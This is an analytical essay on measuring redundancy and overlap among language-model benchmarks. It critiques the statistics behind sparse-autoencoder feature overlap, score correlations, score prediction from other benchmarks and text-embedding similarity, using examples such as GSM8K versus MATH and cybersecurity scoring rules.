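The Qwen Team separately tested whether overlap predicts anything about scores, since none of these patterns shows that it does. For each of the 28 pairs, it calculated the min-normalised overlap and the score correlation, which is high if checkpoints that do well on one benchmark also do well on the other. It then measured how closely these two lists of 28 numbers agree.

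| Agreement between overlap and score correlation | Raw scores | After controlling for MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| Spearman | 0.607 | 0.713 |

Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well the two rankings agree. By both measures, benchmark pairs with more shared features tend to have more strongly correlated scores. The relation is loose, though, because a Pearson correlation of 0.684 means that a linear fit on overlap explains 47 per cent of the variation in score correlation (0.684²).

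The team suspects that general ability makes the raw figure too low. Checkpoints trained for longer tend to score higher on everything, so even unrelated benchmarks have highly correlated scores. GSM8K scores, for instance, correlate strongly with scores on many benchmarks that share few of its features. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) gives a similar warning about correlations between benchmarks from different categories, since the strongest model overall tends to lead on both.

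To remove this effect, the team used partial correlation with MMLU as its measure of general ability. MMLU isn't one of the eight benchmarks. With $\rho_{ij}$ for the correlation between the scores on benchmarks *i* and *j*, and *M* for MMLU, the formula is:

$$\rho_{ij \mid M} = \frac{\rho_{ij} - \rho_{iM}\,\rho_{jM}}{\sqrt{1-\rho_{iM}^2}\,\sqrt{1-\rho_{jM}^2}}$$

The numerator subtracts the correlation that two benchmarks would have if MMLU were the only thing connecting them. The denominator rescales the remainder by how much of each benchmark's variation MMLU does not explain.

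In a hypothetical example, four benchmarks each correlate at 0.95 with MMLU. Two of them correlate at 0.90 with each other, so their partial correlation, controlling for MMLU, is (0.90 − 0.9025)/0.0975, or about −0.03. The other two correlate at 0.96, which gives a partial correlation of (0.96 − 0.9025)/0.0975, or about 0.59. The raw correlations are almost equal, but only the second pair has anything in common beyond what MMLU explains.

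Partial correlations are also sensitive to small changes in the raw correlations when those are this high. If the second pair had a correlation of 0.97 with MMLU instead of 0.95, its partial correlation would fall from 0.59 to 0.32. With only 26 checkpoints, a difference of 0.02 could easily result from which checkpoints the team happened to choose.

Controlling for MMLU moved agreement in the direction the team predicted on both measures, which counts in favour of its explanation. But MMLU is an awkward measure of general ability. Wang and colleagues, who built MMLU-Pro around questions from MMLU, describe MMLU's questions as mostly about knowledge, with little reasoning required. Controlling for MMLU therefore removes some of the overlap in knowledge between MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, but leaves most of the overlap between two code benchmarks. An average over many subjects might better separate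 general ability from knowledge.

The choice of checkpoints also matters, because once the control has removed general progress, much of the remaining difference between checkpoints may come from their data mixtures. A checkpoint trained on extra code should do better on all three code benchmarks, and one trained on extra mathematics should do better on GSM8K and MATH. The control could therefore separate broad subjects more clearly without showing that features capture finer distinctions.

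### How much 28 pairs can show

Section 4 of *Qwen-Scope* gives no confidence intervals or significance tests for these correlations. If the 28 pairs were independent, the usual approximation would give a 95 per cent interval of 0.42 to 0.84 around the raw Pearson figure of 0.684, which is already wide. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the pairs share benchmarks. Each benchmark appears in seven pairs, so one with an unusual format or noisy scores affects a quarter of the data.

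Researchers in other fields often face this problem when they compare two tables of similarities. The neuroscience study *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* points out that the entries of such a table depend on one another, and tests its results by shuffling the labels 10,000 times. A common test of this kind is the Mantel test, which the biostatistician Nathan Mantel published in 1967. Researchers could apply it to benchmarks too.

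1. Put the 28 overlaps in one eight-by-eight table and the 28 score correlations in another, with the benchmarks in the same order.
2. Calculate the correlation between the two tables.
3. Shuffle the names of the benchmarks in one table, moving each row together with its column, and calculate the correlation again.
4. Repeat this for many orders, or for all 40,320 of them, and find the share that match the real tables at least as well as the true order does.

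Each shuffle keeps a benchmark's seven entries together, so the test accounts for the dependence between pairs. If only 1 per cent of the shuffles produce a match at least as close as the true order does, the match is unlikely to be due to chance.

A significant result on this test wouldn't show that overlap matches model scores across all kinds of benchmarks. Suppose the three code benchmarks are very similar in both tables and everything else is noise. A shuffle then does as well as the true order only if it puts the same three benchmarks back together. There are 56 ways to choose three benchmarks out of eight, so this happens in one shuffle out of 56, or 1.8 per cent. The test would therefore give a significant result because of a single cluster of benchmarks that share problems.

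The code cluster alone probably doesn't explain the reported Spearman correlation of 0.607. If the three code pairs ranked highest on both measures and the other 25 pairs were in random order, the expected Spearman correlation would be only 0.29. However, three extreme pairs could raise the Pearson correlation by much more.

A slightly broader division, between code benchmarks and all others, could account for all of the correlation. Of the 28 pairs, 13 are within a group (three code pairs and ten non-code pairs), and 15 combine a code benchmark with a non-code one. If all 13 rank above all 15 on both measures, and the order is otherwise random, the expected Spearman correlation is 0.75, which is higher than both reported values. A researcher who knew only which benchmarks involve programming could therefore, in principle, do as well as the SAE.

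This calculation shows that the two reported correlations can't rule out this pattern, although it doesn't show that the real data have it. It is therefore essential to compare overlap with a simpler predictor, such as the similarity of the questions' text or a label for each benchmark's subject. The section includes no such comparison. Overlap would be much more convincing if it also predicted score correlation among the ten pairs without a code benchmark. Repeating the analysis with only one of the three code benchmarks would also help, though it would leave just 15 pairs.

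Benchmark size could also make feature overlap and score correlation rise together. A benchmark with many questions tends to have high min-normalised overlaps and more precise scores. At 60 per cent correct, chance error is about 2.2 percentage points on 500 questions and 0.4 on 12,000. Random error lowers correlations, so larger benchmarks also tend to have higher score correlations. Sampling the same number of questions from each benchmark would remove this problem from both measures.

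Checkpoints with different training lengths and data mixtures are a sensible sample for a developer who wants to rank her own checkpoints, but the result may not apply to models from other developers, which also differ in architecture, training methods and intended use. For example, scores on two benchmarks could rise together throughout one developer's training runs because her data always contain both kinds of problem in similar proportions, while another developer's model could score well on one benchmark and poorly on the other.

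### Whether MATH can replace GSM8K

The Qwen Team recommends keeping benchmarks with low mutual overlap, because they test different abilities, and treats those with high overlap as candidates for merging. A new benchmark that overlaps little with anything already in a suite is a good candidate to add. The team's main example is that a suite with MATH can "safely drop GSM8K with little loss of discriminative information", because MATH covers 63 per cent of GSM8K's features.

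The word "safely" isn't justified until the other 37 per cent of features are explained. They may be unimportant: they could represent the objects in word problems, or they could be rare features that a second set of grade-school problems would also miss, which a split-half comparison would reveal. But they could also include something that matters for scores, such as keeping track of quantities through a story. The percentage alone isn't enough to tell which is the case.

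Comparing model scores is a more direct way to test whether MATH makes GSM8K unnecessary for ranking models. If it does, the two benchmarks should rank models in much the same order. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores on both for 25 base models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, all evaluated with the same pipeline. The correlations below are calculated from these published scores.

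| Models | Number | Spearman correlation between GSM8K and MATH |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 0.88 |
| The strongest on both benchmarks | 13 | 0.19 |
| Qwen models among those 13 | 11 | 0.68 |

MATH scores predict GSM8K scores well across the full range of models, but that range runs from Gemma 3 1B, which solves 2 per cent of GSM8K, to Qwen3-235B, which solves 94 per cent. Almost any two benchmarks would rank such different models similarly. Among the 13 models that lead on both benchmarks, the agreement nearly disappears, with 32 of the 78 pairs ordered differently. Correlations always fall when the range is narrower, but the drop matters here because developers mostly have to choose between models of similar strength.

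Two models from other developers account for much of the disagreement. Llama 4 Maverick ranks second on MATH but twelfth on GSM8K, and DeepSeek-V3 ranks fourth and thirteenth. The benchmarks disagree on 19 of the 23 pairs that include at least one of these models, compared with 13 of the 55 pairs of Qwen models. The advice therefore works better within one developer's family of models than across families, as might be expected from a study of checkpoints, although two outside models are very few to judge by.

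Some of these differences are too large to be chance. Maverick scores higher than Qwen2.5-32B on MATH (63.3 to 57.7) but lower on GSM8K (87.7 to 92.9), a reversal that a developer who dropped GSM8K would miss. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so the standard error of the five-point gap is only about 1.1 points.

GSM8K can also separate weak models that MATH can't. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B score 20.5 and 19.5 on MATH, a difference that could easily be chance, but 55.3 and 41.6 on GSM8K. Harder problems give less information when a model fails most of them. This matters for the Qwen Team's intended use, because a developer ranking checkpoints will have many weak ones from early in training. Feature overlap can't show this advantage because it doesn't measure how hard the questions are.

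A better reason to drop GSM8K for strong models is that they already solve nearly all of it. *TheoremQA* noted in 2023 that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had both reached 92 per cent. A developer can see from a few scores that a benchmark is near its ceiling, and such a benchmark can't distinguish between later models, whether or not another benchmark shares its features.

The advice about adding benchmarks has a similar weakness. Low overlap with the existing suite may come from an unfamiliar language, an unusual prompt format or a very large number of questions. MATH would look 90 per cent new to a suite that contained only GSM8K if containment were the only measure. It's reasonable to look more closely at a benchmark with low overlap, but someone still has to read the questions and check that models' scores on it differ in a useful way.

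### Redundancy within a single benchmark

The Qwen Team also used features to study how many questions a developer needs from a single benchmark. It calls a benchmark redundant if a small random subset of its questions ranks models in nearly the same order as the full set.

To measure this from scores, the team ranks its 26 checkpoints on the full benchmark and again on a random subset. It compares the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if they agree completely and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The share of model pairs in the same order is (τ + 1)/2, so a τ of 0.8 means that the subset preserves the order of 90 per cent of pairs. With $\tau_n$ for the average τ over subsets of *n* questions, and *N* for the number of questions in the benchmark, score-based redundancy is the average over all subset sizes:

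$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\tau_n$$

Feature redundancy uses the coverage curve $c_n$ in place of $\tau_n$ and corrects for the size of the footprint. Written as two factors, it is:

$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}(D) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}c_n\right)\cdot\frac{N}{|F(D)|}$$

Feature redundancy ranks the 17 benchmarks in nearly the same order as a measure based on 26 checkpoints, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.85. This is the team's strongest result, and it is more surprising than the overlap matrix because feature redundancy uses only the questions and one model's activations, with no information about which answers are correct.

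Most of the differences in feature redundancy must come from the rest of the formula, because its first factor, the area under the coverage curve, can't vary much. The curve reaches 1 when *n* = *N*, and on average each new question adds no more features than the one before. The curve therefore never falls below the straight line $c_n = n/N$. That line has an average height of (*N* + 1)/(2*N*), just over one half, and no curve can average more than 1. So the area differs between large benchmarks by less than a factor of two.

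The second factor, *N*/|*F*(*D*)|, has no such limit. Cao and colleagues used a different procedure, but their SAE counts give a rough idea of how much this factor varies. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number of questions per 1 per cent of features varies nearly sevenfold, from about 370 for ARC-Challenge to 2,500 for MATH. Across the six benchmarks in their table, this ratio has a rank correlation of 0.66 with the number of questions. Feature redundancy is thus mostly a count of questions per distinct feature, which tends to be higher for larger benchmarks.

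Score-based redundancy also rises with the number of questions. Suppose that two checkpoints differ by 2.5 percentage points on the full benchmark and disagree about a quarter of its questions. The per-question difference then has a standard deviation σ of about 0.5. With δ for the gap of 0.025, a normal approximation to the random subsets gives:

$$\mathcal{R} \approx a\,\frac{1-\Phi(a)}{\varphi(a)}, \qquad a = \frac{\delta\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}$$

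Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative probability. The result is 0.66 for a benchmark of 400 questions, 0.84 for 1,600 and 0.95 for 6,400, although the questions are equally informative in all three. Half of the largest benchmark is 3,200 questions, which is more than enough to rank the two checkpoints, while half of the smallest is only 200.

Both measures would therefore rise together across a set of benchmarks that differed only in size. The partial correlation formula gives only a rough idea of how much of the 0.85 correlation comes from this. If size had a rank correlation of 0.66 with both measures, controlling for it would reduce the correlation between them from 0.85 to 0.73; if size had a rank correlation of 0.9 with both, the result would be 0.21. The team doesn't report this control, which requires only the number of questions in each benchmark.

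The team gives two examples that suggest size doesn't fully explain redundancy. GSM8K has 1,319 questions and MMLU-Redux, a corrected sample of MMLU, has 3,000, but GSM8K is more redundant by both measures. SuperGPQA has 26,529 questions and relatively low redundancy. These cases make it less likely that the correlation between size and redundancy is as high as 0.9. They also fit the benchmarks' content, since GSM8K's grade-school word problems resemble one another much more than SuperGPQA's questions from 285 disciplines do.

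However, part of the agreement in these examples may come from differences in models' scores. Among the 25 models in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, scores range from 2 to 94 per cent on GSM8K, from 26 to 87 on MMLU-Redux and from 7 to 44 on SuperGPQA. If the 26 checkpoints follow a similar pattern, their scores differ most on GSM8K, and larger differences take fewer questions to detect. The SAE analysis does not account for these differences, so it could fail badly on a benchmark whose varied questions still make the checkpoints easy to rank, or on one with near-identical questions that every checkpoint gets right.

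Several of the 17 benchmarks also overlap in content. MMLU-Redux, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU (a translation into other languages) all use material from MMLU, and the three code benchmarks also share problems. As with the 28 pairs, there are therefore fewer independent cases than the total. Even if all 17 benchmarks were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation would be roughly 0.6 to 0.95.

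How much computation the SAE method saves depends on whether a developer already has model results for the benchmark. To calculate score-based redundancy, she can run each checkpoint on every question once, store the results and draw as many random subsets from them as she likes. The team argues that score-based redundancy requires model evaluations on many random subsets, but the stored results provide these without further runs. If she already tests her checkpoints on the full benchmark, the calculation takes almost no extra computation. The SAE method is more useful for a new benchmark on which few models have been tested.

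The team also warns that high redundancy doesn't mean low quality, since similar questions can make a score more precise or cover a narrow field thoroughly. It intends the measure only for developers who want to rank checkpoints with less computation and can accept some loss of reliability. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) similarly notes that a redundant benchmark can be worth keeping to represent an ability that several others also measure. For a model that solves 90 per cent of GSM8K, using a random quarter of the questions doubles the standard error, from about 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points. That may be fine for spotting a failed training run but is too much for choosing between two good ones.

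## Overlap inferred from model scores and from question text

The Qwen Team used model scores to check its feature overlaps, but developers can also measure overlap from scores alone. If enough models have public results on both benchmarks, this requires no new model runs. Developers can also compare the text of the questions, which requires neither scores nor access to a model's internal activity. Each of these three methods can detect overlap where the other two detect little.

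### How many independent scores a suite gives

A suite of six benchmarks gives six scores per model, but if all six put models in the same order, one would be enough to rank them. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, use effective dimensionality to estimate how many independent scores a suite provides. They arrange the scores in a table of benchmarks by models, subtract each benchmark's average, and use principal component analysis to split the remaining variation into uncorrelated directions. With $\lambda_i$ for the share of the variation along direction *i*, the formula is:

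$$\mathrm{ED} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If all the variation lies along one direction, the result is 1. If it is spread equally over six, the result is 6.

For example, if two benchmarks' standardised scores have a correlation of *r*, the two shares are (1 + *r*)/2 and (1 − *r*)/2, and the formula becomes 2/(1 + *r*²). The effective dimensionality is 2 when the benchmarks are uncorrelated, 1.6 when *r* is 0.5, and 1.04 when *r* is 0.96.

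Sha and Zhao applied the measure to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which covered six benchmarks. Across 4,576 models, the effective dimensionality was only 1.66. MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, were the most similar pair, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, changed it by 0.30.

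Sha and Zhao's conclusion that the other 4.3 scores are redundant is too strong. If every pair of *k* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the formula becomes *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*²). Six benchmarks would have an effective dimensionality of 1.66 if every pair had a correlation of about 0.72, and each would then explain only 52 per cent of the variation in any other. A suite can therefore have an effective dimensionality below 2 even if no two of its benchmarks are close substitutes.

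Even MMLU-Pro has some effect on the ranking. When Sha and Zhao left it out of the average, about 97 per cent of model pairs stayed in the same order (calculated from their Kendall's τ of 0.946), but the leading model fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

Score correlations also depend heavily on which models are compared. MATH and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, have a rank correlation of about 0.50 across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a subset of 188 with a higher proportion of well-known models, even though the questions are the same. Feature overlap doesn't depend on a set of compared models, although it does depend on the one model and SAE that the researcher chooses.

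### Predicting scores from other scores

If benchmarks overlap, a model's score on one should be predictable from its scores on others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* tests this with BenchPress, a four-step prediction method, using public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3 per cent of the possible scores are available.

1. Transform percentage scores so that differences near 0 and 100 count for more.
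2. Put all the benchmarks on a common scale.
3. Estimate each missing score from the model's average, the benchmark's average and a correction. The correction uses two fitted numbers for each model and two for each benchmark.
4. Convert the estimate back to the original scale.

With half of each model's known scores hidden, BenchPress predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points when every score was predicted from the benchmark's average. It put 83.8 per cent of model pairs in the right order, or 92.1 per cent of pairs at least five points apart. This is accurate enough for a rough comparison but often not for choosing between two similar models.

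The researchers then looked for a small set of probe benchmarks that a developer could run in place of the rest. They built the set one benchmark at a time, each time adding the one that most reduced the overall error. The first five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. With these, the median error was 3.93 points. Restricting the search to cheaper benchmarks raised it to 4.55.

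Both figures make the predictions look more accurate than they are, because they count each probe score as a prediction with no error and because the researchers chose the probes using the same scores on which they measured the error. The researchers acknowledge both points and warn that the figures don't show how well these probes would work elsewhere.

A more realistic test predicted the scores of 27 models, each from models released before it. The median error was 4.83 points with five randomly chosen scores revealed and 2.57 with ten. The paper's description suggests that revealed scores again count as having no error, which would explain some of the improvement. If a model had 25 known scores and ten were revealed, the median of all 25 errors would be the third smallest of the 15 errors on predicted scores. The 4.6 points from the hidden-score test is therefore a better guide.

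*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* predicts 51 models' scores on each of 12 benchmarks from their scores on the other 11. The benchmarks test spatial reasoning and related skills that robots need. For each benchmark, the researchers left out one model, fitted a linear regression to the rest, and used it to predict the missing score from the left-out model's other results. They repeated this for every model. The predictions explained between 32 and 73 per cent of the variation in scores.

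The most predictable benchmark was Where2Place, which asks models to point to a location in an image. Its best predictor was RefSpatial-Bench, the only other pointing benchmark in the suite, so in this case the overlap inferred from scores matches what the questions ask for.

RealWorldQA was the least predictable benchmark. The researchers note that low predictability can come from noise as well as from a distinct ability. Random variation in which questions were chosen probably isn't the main reason, because with 765 questions it would account for only about 4 per cent of the variation between models (calculated from the published average and spread). Differences in test procedure could matter more, since the researchers combined published scores with results from their own runs.

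Predicting scores is also harder than predicting ranks. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench have the suite's highest rank correlation, 0.88, but all 11 other benchmarks together explain only 46 per cent of the variation in EmbSpatial scores. A developer may therefore be able to drop a benchmark when ranking models but still need it to estimate the size of the differences between them.

### Correlations from very few models

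Public results are incomplete, so many pairs of benchmarks have few models in common. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* reports a correlation of 0.99 between GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests web search. Only five models have scores on both, all among the strongest available. The researchers warn that with so few and such similar models, nearly any two benchmarks will correlate.

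Chance alone can produce high correlations in samples this small. If two benchmarks are unrelated and their scores follow a normal distribution, scores from five models will have a correlation of at least 0.85 in magnitude about 7 per cent of the time. A search through 20 such benchmarks would find at least one correlation this strong about 76 per cent of the time, if the 20 are independent.

The paper claims that most benchmark scores can be inferred from one well-chosen other benchmark. For 127 of 132 benchmarks, the researchers found another with a correlation of at least 0.85, but they required only five shared models, which weakens the claim. Many of these matches may be real, especially those based on more models. A developer should still check how many models a correlation is based on before dropping a benchmark because of it.

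### Comparing the text of the questions

A text embedding is a vector that a language model produces to represent the meaning of a passage. Passages with similar meanings should have vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors *u* and *v*, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The simplest way to compare two benchmarks is to average each one's question vectors and calculate the similarity of the averages. This can hide large differences. If one benchmark has two questions with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both questions in another have the vector (0.7, 0.7), the averages have a similarity of 1, although no question in the first benchmark has a similarity above 0.71 with any in the second. A better method would find the closest match in the second benchmark for each question in the first. Like containment,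 it could give different results in the two directions.

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) compared text similarity with model rankings on 23 cybersecurity tasks from eight benchmarks. They removed standard instructions from the questions, averaged the embeddings for each task, and calculated the similarity of all 253 pairs of tasks. They also measured how similarly the two tasks in each pair ranked ten models. The two measures had a correlation of 0.516 (Mantel test, p < 0.002).

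Text similarity therefore partly predicts which tests rank models alike, even within a single field. The Qwen Team's corresponding figure for feature overlap was 0.684, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different benchmarks and models. The cybersecurity study's rankings are also noisy because it used only ten models, which probably lowers its figure. On the other hand, 38 of its 253 pairs are pairs of tasks from the same benchmark (calculated from the number of tasks in each benchmark), where a shared test procedure may make the rankings more similar.

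Topic similarity is much less useful for individual questions. Two programming problems can use the same software library and still require very different reasoning. In BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of only 0.06 between how many libraries two problems share and how similarly models perform on them. They also found that 100 problems from one library had almost the same effective dimensionality (about 18) as 100 problems from seven libraries (about 19).

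A developer can also shorten a benchmark by dropping one of two questions if their wording is nearly identical or the same models get both right. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* reviews several methods for shortening benchmarks, most of which need many models' results on individual questions. One of these, EssenceBench, uses a genetic algorithm to search for a good subset and makes benchmarks up to 20 times smaller. Scales++ is an exception that uses embeddings based on cognitive scales and needs no earlier results. It reduces the cost 18-fold with an average error of 2.9 per cent.

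### What features could add to text

The three measures differ in what they need and in what they can miss.

| Measure | What it needs | Work for a new benchmark | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score correlation | Results from a varied set of models | Every model answers every question, unless results are public | Why the scores agree |
| Text similarity | Questions and an embedding model | One pass over each question, often with a small model | Skills shared by differently worded questions; scoring rules |
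| Feature overlap | Questions, a model with accessible activations and an SAE for it | One pass over each question | Anything the SAE fails to capture; difficulty; scoring rules |

Text similarity is the natural alternative to feature overlap because it takes similarly little compute and doesn't need an SAE. SAE features might still do better because they have labels, so a researcher can see what two benchmarks share instead of getting only a number. They also come from a language model that is about to answer the question, so they might reflect the operation needed to answer it as well as the topic.

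A researcher could test whether feature labels help by giving one group of people the labels of features that only one benchmark activates, and another group a sample of that benchmark's questions that are furthest from the other benchmark in embedding space. Both groups would then predict which new questions a model will get wrong. If the first group did no better than the second, the labels would add little practical value.

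Testing the second reason requires a direct comparison on the same benchmarks and models. Feature overlap should still predict score correlation after controlling for text similarity. The comparison should also include the cosine similarity of the language model's raw activation vectors, which contain the same information about the model's processing without requiring an SAE. If raw activations worked as well as features, the benefit would come from using the model's internal activity, and the SAE would be useful mainly for its labels.

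### When different tests rank models alike

General ability can make scores agree even when the questions have little in common. The Qwen Team tried to remove its effect by controlling for MMLU. The audit of physical AI benchmarks estimated general ability from nine benchmarks outside that field. The main direction of variation in scores on its 12 physical AI benchmarks correlated at 0.95 with this estimate. Removing the effect of general ability reduced the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.487 to 0.250, so about half of their agreement was not specific to physical AI.

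MMLU-Pro's subjects are an even clearer example. Sha and Zhao found an average rank correlation of 0.95 between its 14 subjects, which range from the sciences to the humanities, and 0.99 between mathematics and physics. Features would probably separate most of these subjects easily, since chemistry and history questions, for example, mention very different things. A few subjects may be enough to rank today's models, but a developer who has just trained a model on many legal texts would be unwise to infer its legal knowledge from its chemistry score.

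Sha and Zhao likewise warn that two questions may test different abilities that current models happen to have in similar proportions. A new training method could break that pattern without changing the questions. Prediction methods also depend on such patterns. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, removing every benchmark in the target's category made no detectable difference to the prediction error, but removing the benchmarks most strongly correlated with the target increased it.

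Differences in difficulty between tasks can also be mistaken for redundancy. Berriche and colleagues report that one component explains 95.25 per cent of the variation in their table of scores for ten models on 23 tasks, and conclude that most of the tasks measure the same broad ability. However, they describe standardising the table's columns, and each column seems to hold one model's scores. If so, the main component may largely reflect that some tasks are harder than others for every model. Sha and Zhao avoid this problem by first subtracting each task's average score.

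### When similar tests rank models differently

CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, two of the cybersecurity benchmarks, both test how well models rate the severity of a software vulnerability and name the group behind an attack. Berriche and colleagues report that the two benchmarks' rankings of ten models correlate only weakly, with a Kendall's τ-b (which allows for ties) of 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attribution.

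The paper's reported figure for severity doesn't match its published scores. The scores from the original test procedures give a τ-b of 0.58, counting a lower error as better on CTI-Bench. The same calculation for attribution, using CTI-Bench's more lenient scoring, gives 0.20, which is close to the reported figure. The two severity tests therefore probably agree more than the paper states, though still far from perfectly. For example, RedSage-Qwen3, a model specialised in cybersecurity, ranks third on one and eighth on the other.

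Differences in how the benchmarks extract and score answers are a likely cause. CTI-Bench accepts the last severity rating anywhere in a response, while AthenaBench accepts one only from the final line. When Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same stored responses, the results differed in 30.4 per cent of the cases where at least one rule found a rating. AthenaBench also leaves unreadable answers out of its average, so a model can score well with only a few readable answers.

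For attribution, CTI-Bench has a lenient score that gives credit for naming a related group. Llama 3.3 gets 44 per cent under CTI-Bench's strict rule and 70 per cent under the lenient one, but zero on AthenaBench. Scoring may not explain the whole difference, because the two benchmarks may use different cases. CTI-Bench also has only 50 attribution questions, so its attribution scores have a standard error of up to seven percentage points.

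A third benchmark, RedSage-Bench, isolates the effect of scoring because its software applies several rules to the same responses. Exact match accepts only the correct letter, while prefix match allows text after it. Primus-Merged, another specialised model, scores 0.3 per cent under exact match and 80.0 per cent under prefix match because it often adds an explanation after the letter. Across all ten models, the rankings under these two rules have a τ-b of 0.72 (calculated from the published scores), and Foundation-Sec falls from fifth place to eighth.

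Feature overlap can't detect this difference, because a footprint depends only on the questions and on the model and SAE that process them. Scoring happens after the model answers, so neither a different scoring rule nor errors in the reference answers can change which features were active on the question. The exact-match and prefix-match versions of RedSage-Bench therefore have identical footprints, and every measure of overlap between them is 100 per cent.

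Text embeddings have the same limitation. Reading features while the model writes its answer would help only partly, since they might show that the model is explaining its choice but not whether the scoring rule accepts an explanation. Instructions about the answer's format, however, are part of the prompt, so they can affect the footprint. If two benchmarks have high feature overlap but rank models differently, a developer should compare their scoring code and rescore the same stored answers under both rules before concluding that the features are misleading.

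## Which features one benchmark covers and another leaves out

An overlap figure doesn't show which features two benchmarks share, or which ones only one of them activates. A developer deciding whether to drop GSM8K, for example, needs to know what the 37 per cent of its features that MATH doesn't activate represent. If they represent skills she wants to test, dropping GSM8K could reduce the content validity of her remaining set of benchmarks.

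Bohacek and colleagues' Competency Gaps method scores every feature by how strongly a benchmark activates it. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares how often each feature is active in different collections of text. Both methods produce lists of labelled features that a person can check against the benchmark questions.

### How Competency Gaps scores coverage

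The method has four steps.

1. Run every question through the model and its SAE, and average each feature's score over the question's tokens.
2. Add up a feature's averages over all the questions in the benchmark.
3. Divide this total by the mean total of all the features in the dictionary. The result is the feature's coverage score for the benchmark.
4. Average the coverage scores over the suite, counting zero for any benchmark that never activates the feature.

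With $\tilde{s}_{c,i}$ for the average score of feature *c* on question *i*, $D_b$ for the questions in benchmark *b*, *C* for the dictionary and *B* for the suite, the two scores are:

$$\chi(b,c) = \frac{\sum_{i \in D_b} \tilde{s}_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c' \in C}\sum_{i \in D_b} \tilde{s}_{c',i}}, \qquad X(c) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\chi(b,c)$$

In an invented example, a dictionary has three features and benchmark A has two questions, one four tokens long and the other ten. The second benchmark's scores are given rather than calculated.

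| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (4 tokens), sum of scores | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Question 1, average per token | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 2 (10 tokens), sum of scores | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Question 2, average per token | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of the averages | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Coverage score in A | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Coverage score in B | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0 |
| Coverage score in the suite | 1.43 | 1.58 | 0 |

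The totals in A have a mean of 4/3, so feature 1 scores 3 ÷ (4/3) = 2.25. The coverage scores in a benchmark always average 1, so each score is relative to the benchmark's other features. If feature 1 were four times as active in A, feature 2's score would fall from 0.75 to 0.23, even though the questions would activate feature 2 as much as before.

Bohacek and colleagues call a feature missing if its score is below *e*⁻⁵, which is about 0.0067. If they meant 10⁻⁵, which programmers write as 1e-5, a missing feature would be almost completely inactive. Of the remaining features, the lowest tenth count as under-represented and the highest tenth as over-represented. Each group always contains a tenth of these features, so the existence of the two groups doesn't show that a suite is unbalanced.

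A feature can also count as missing from a large suite even though it isn't missing from one of the suite's benchmarks. If it scores 0.05 in one benchmark and zero in nine others, its average is 0.005, which falls below the threshold for missing features.

### What ten benchmarks leave out

For Llama 3.1 8B, most features have low coverage scores across the ten-benchmark suite and a few have very high ones. Bohacek and colleagues found that the whole suite misses 314 features, which they give as 1 per cent of the dictionary. On its own, every benchmark except Vectara, which tests whether models invent facts when they summarise documents, misses at least 30 per cent of the features.

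| Coverage in the suite | Examples of feature labels |
|---|---|
| Among the ten highest | English Premier League football; the start of a new conversation or topic |
| Among the ten lowest | The assistant keeping professional boundaries in roleplay; references to the user's messages |
| Missing | The assistant explaining why it needs more information; the assistant explaining its limitations; regulatory compliance |

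The researchers conclude that their benchmarks neglect refusals and discussion of the AI itself. That is probably true of this suite, but one might expect it from benchmarks that test factuality, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. The method also makes this result more likely because it measures feature activations only on the questions, and a feature for an assistant explaining its limitations may activate mainly in the answers.

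In a separate test on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, the researchers analyzed the answers as well. A feature for rejecting sexual or other inappropriate requests was still among the least covered. Including the answers therefore doesn't remove every gap of this kind, although it would be a fairer way to look for such gaps in the main suite.

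The football features at the top are harder to explain, since none of the ten benchmarks is about football. Vectara is a likely source because many of its documents are news articles. The suite's average weights every benchmark equally, so a feature that scores 200 in Vectara and zero in the other nine would still score 20 overall. Some other results also suggest that Vectara has a large influence. Among features the researchers matched to general qualities such as creativity, the highest coverage score was 17.7 in Vectara and no more than 2.0 in any other benchmark. Recalculating the suite's scores without Vectara would show how much of the football result, and of the suite's nearly complete coverage, comes from that benchmark.

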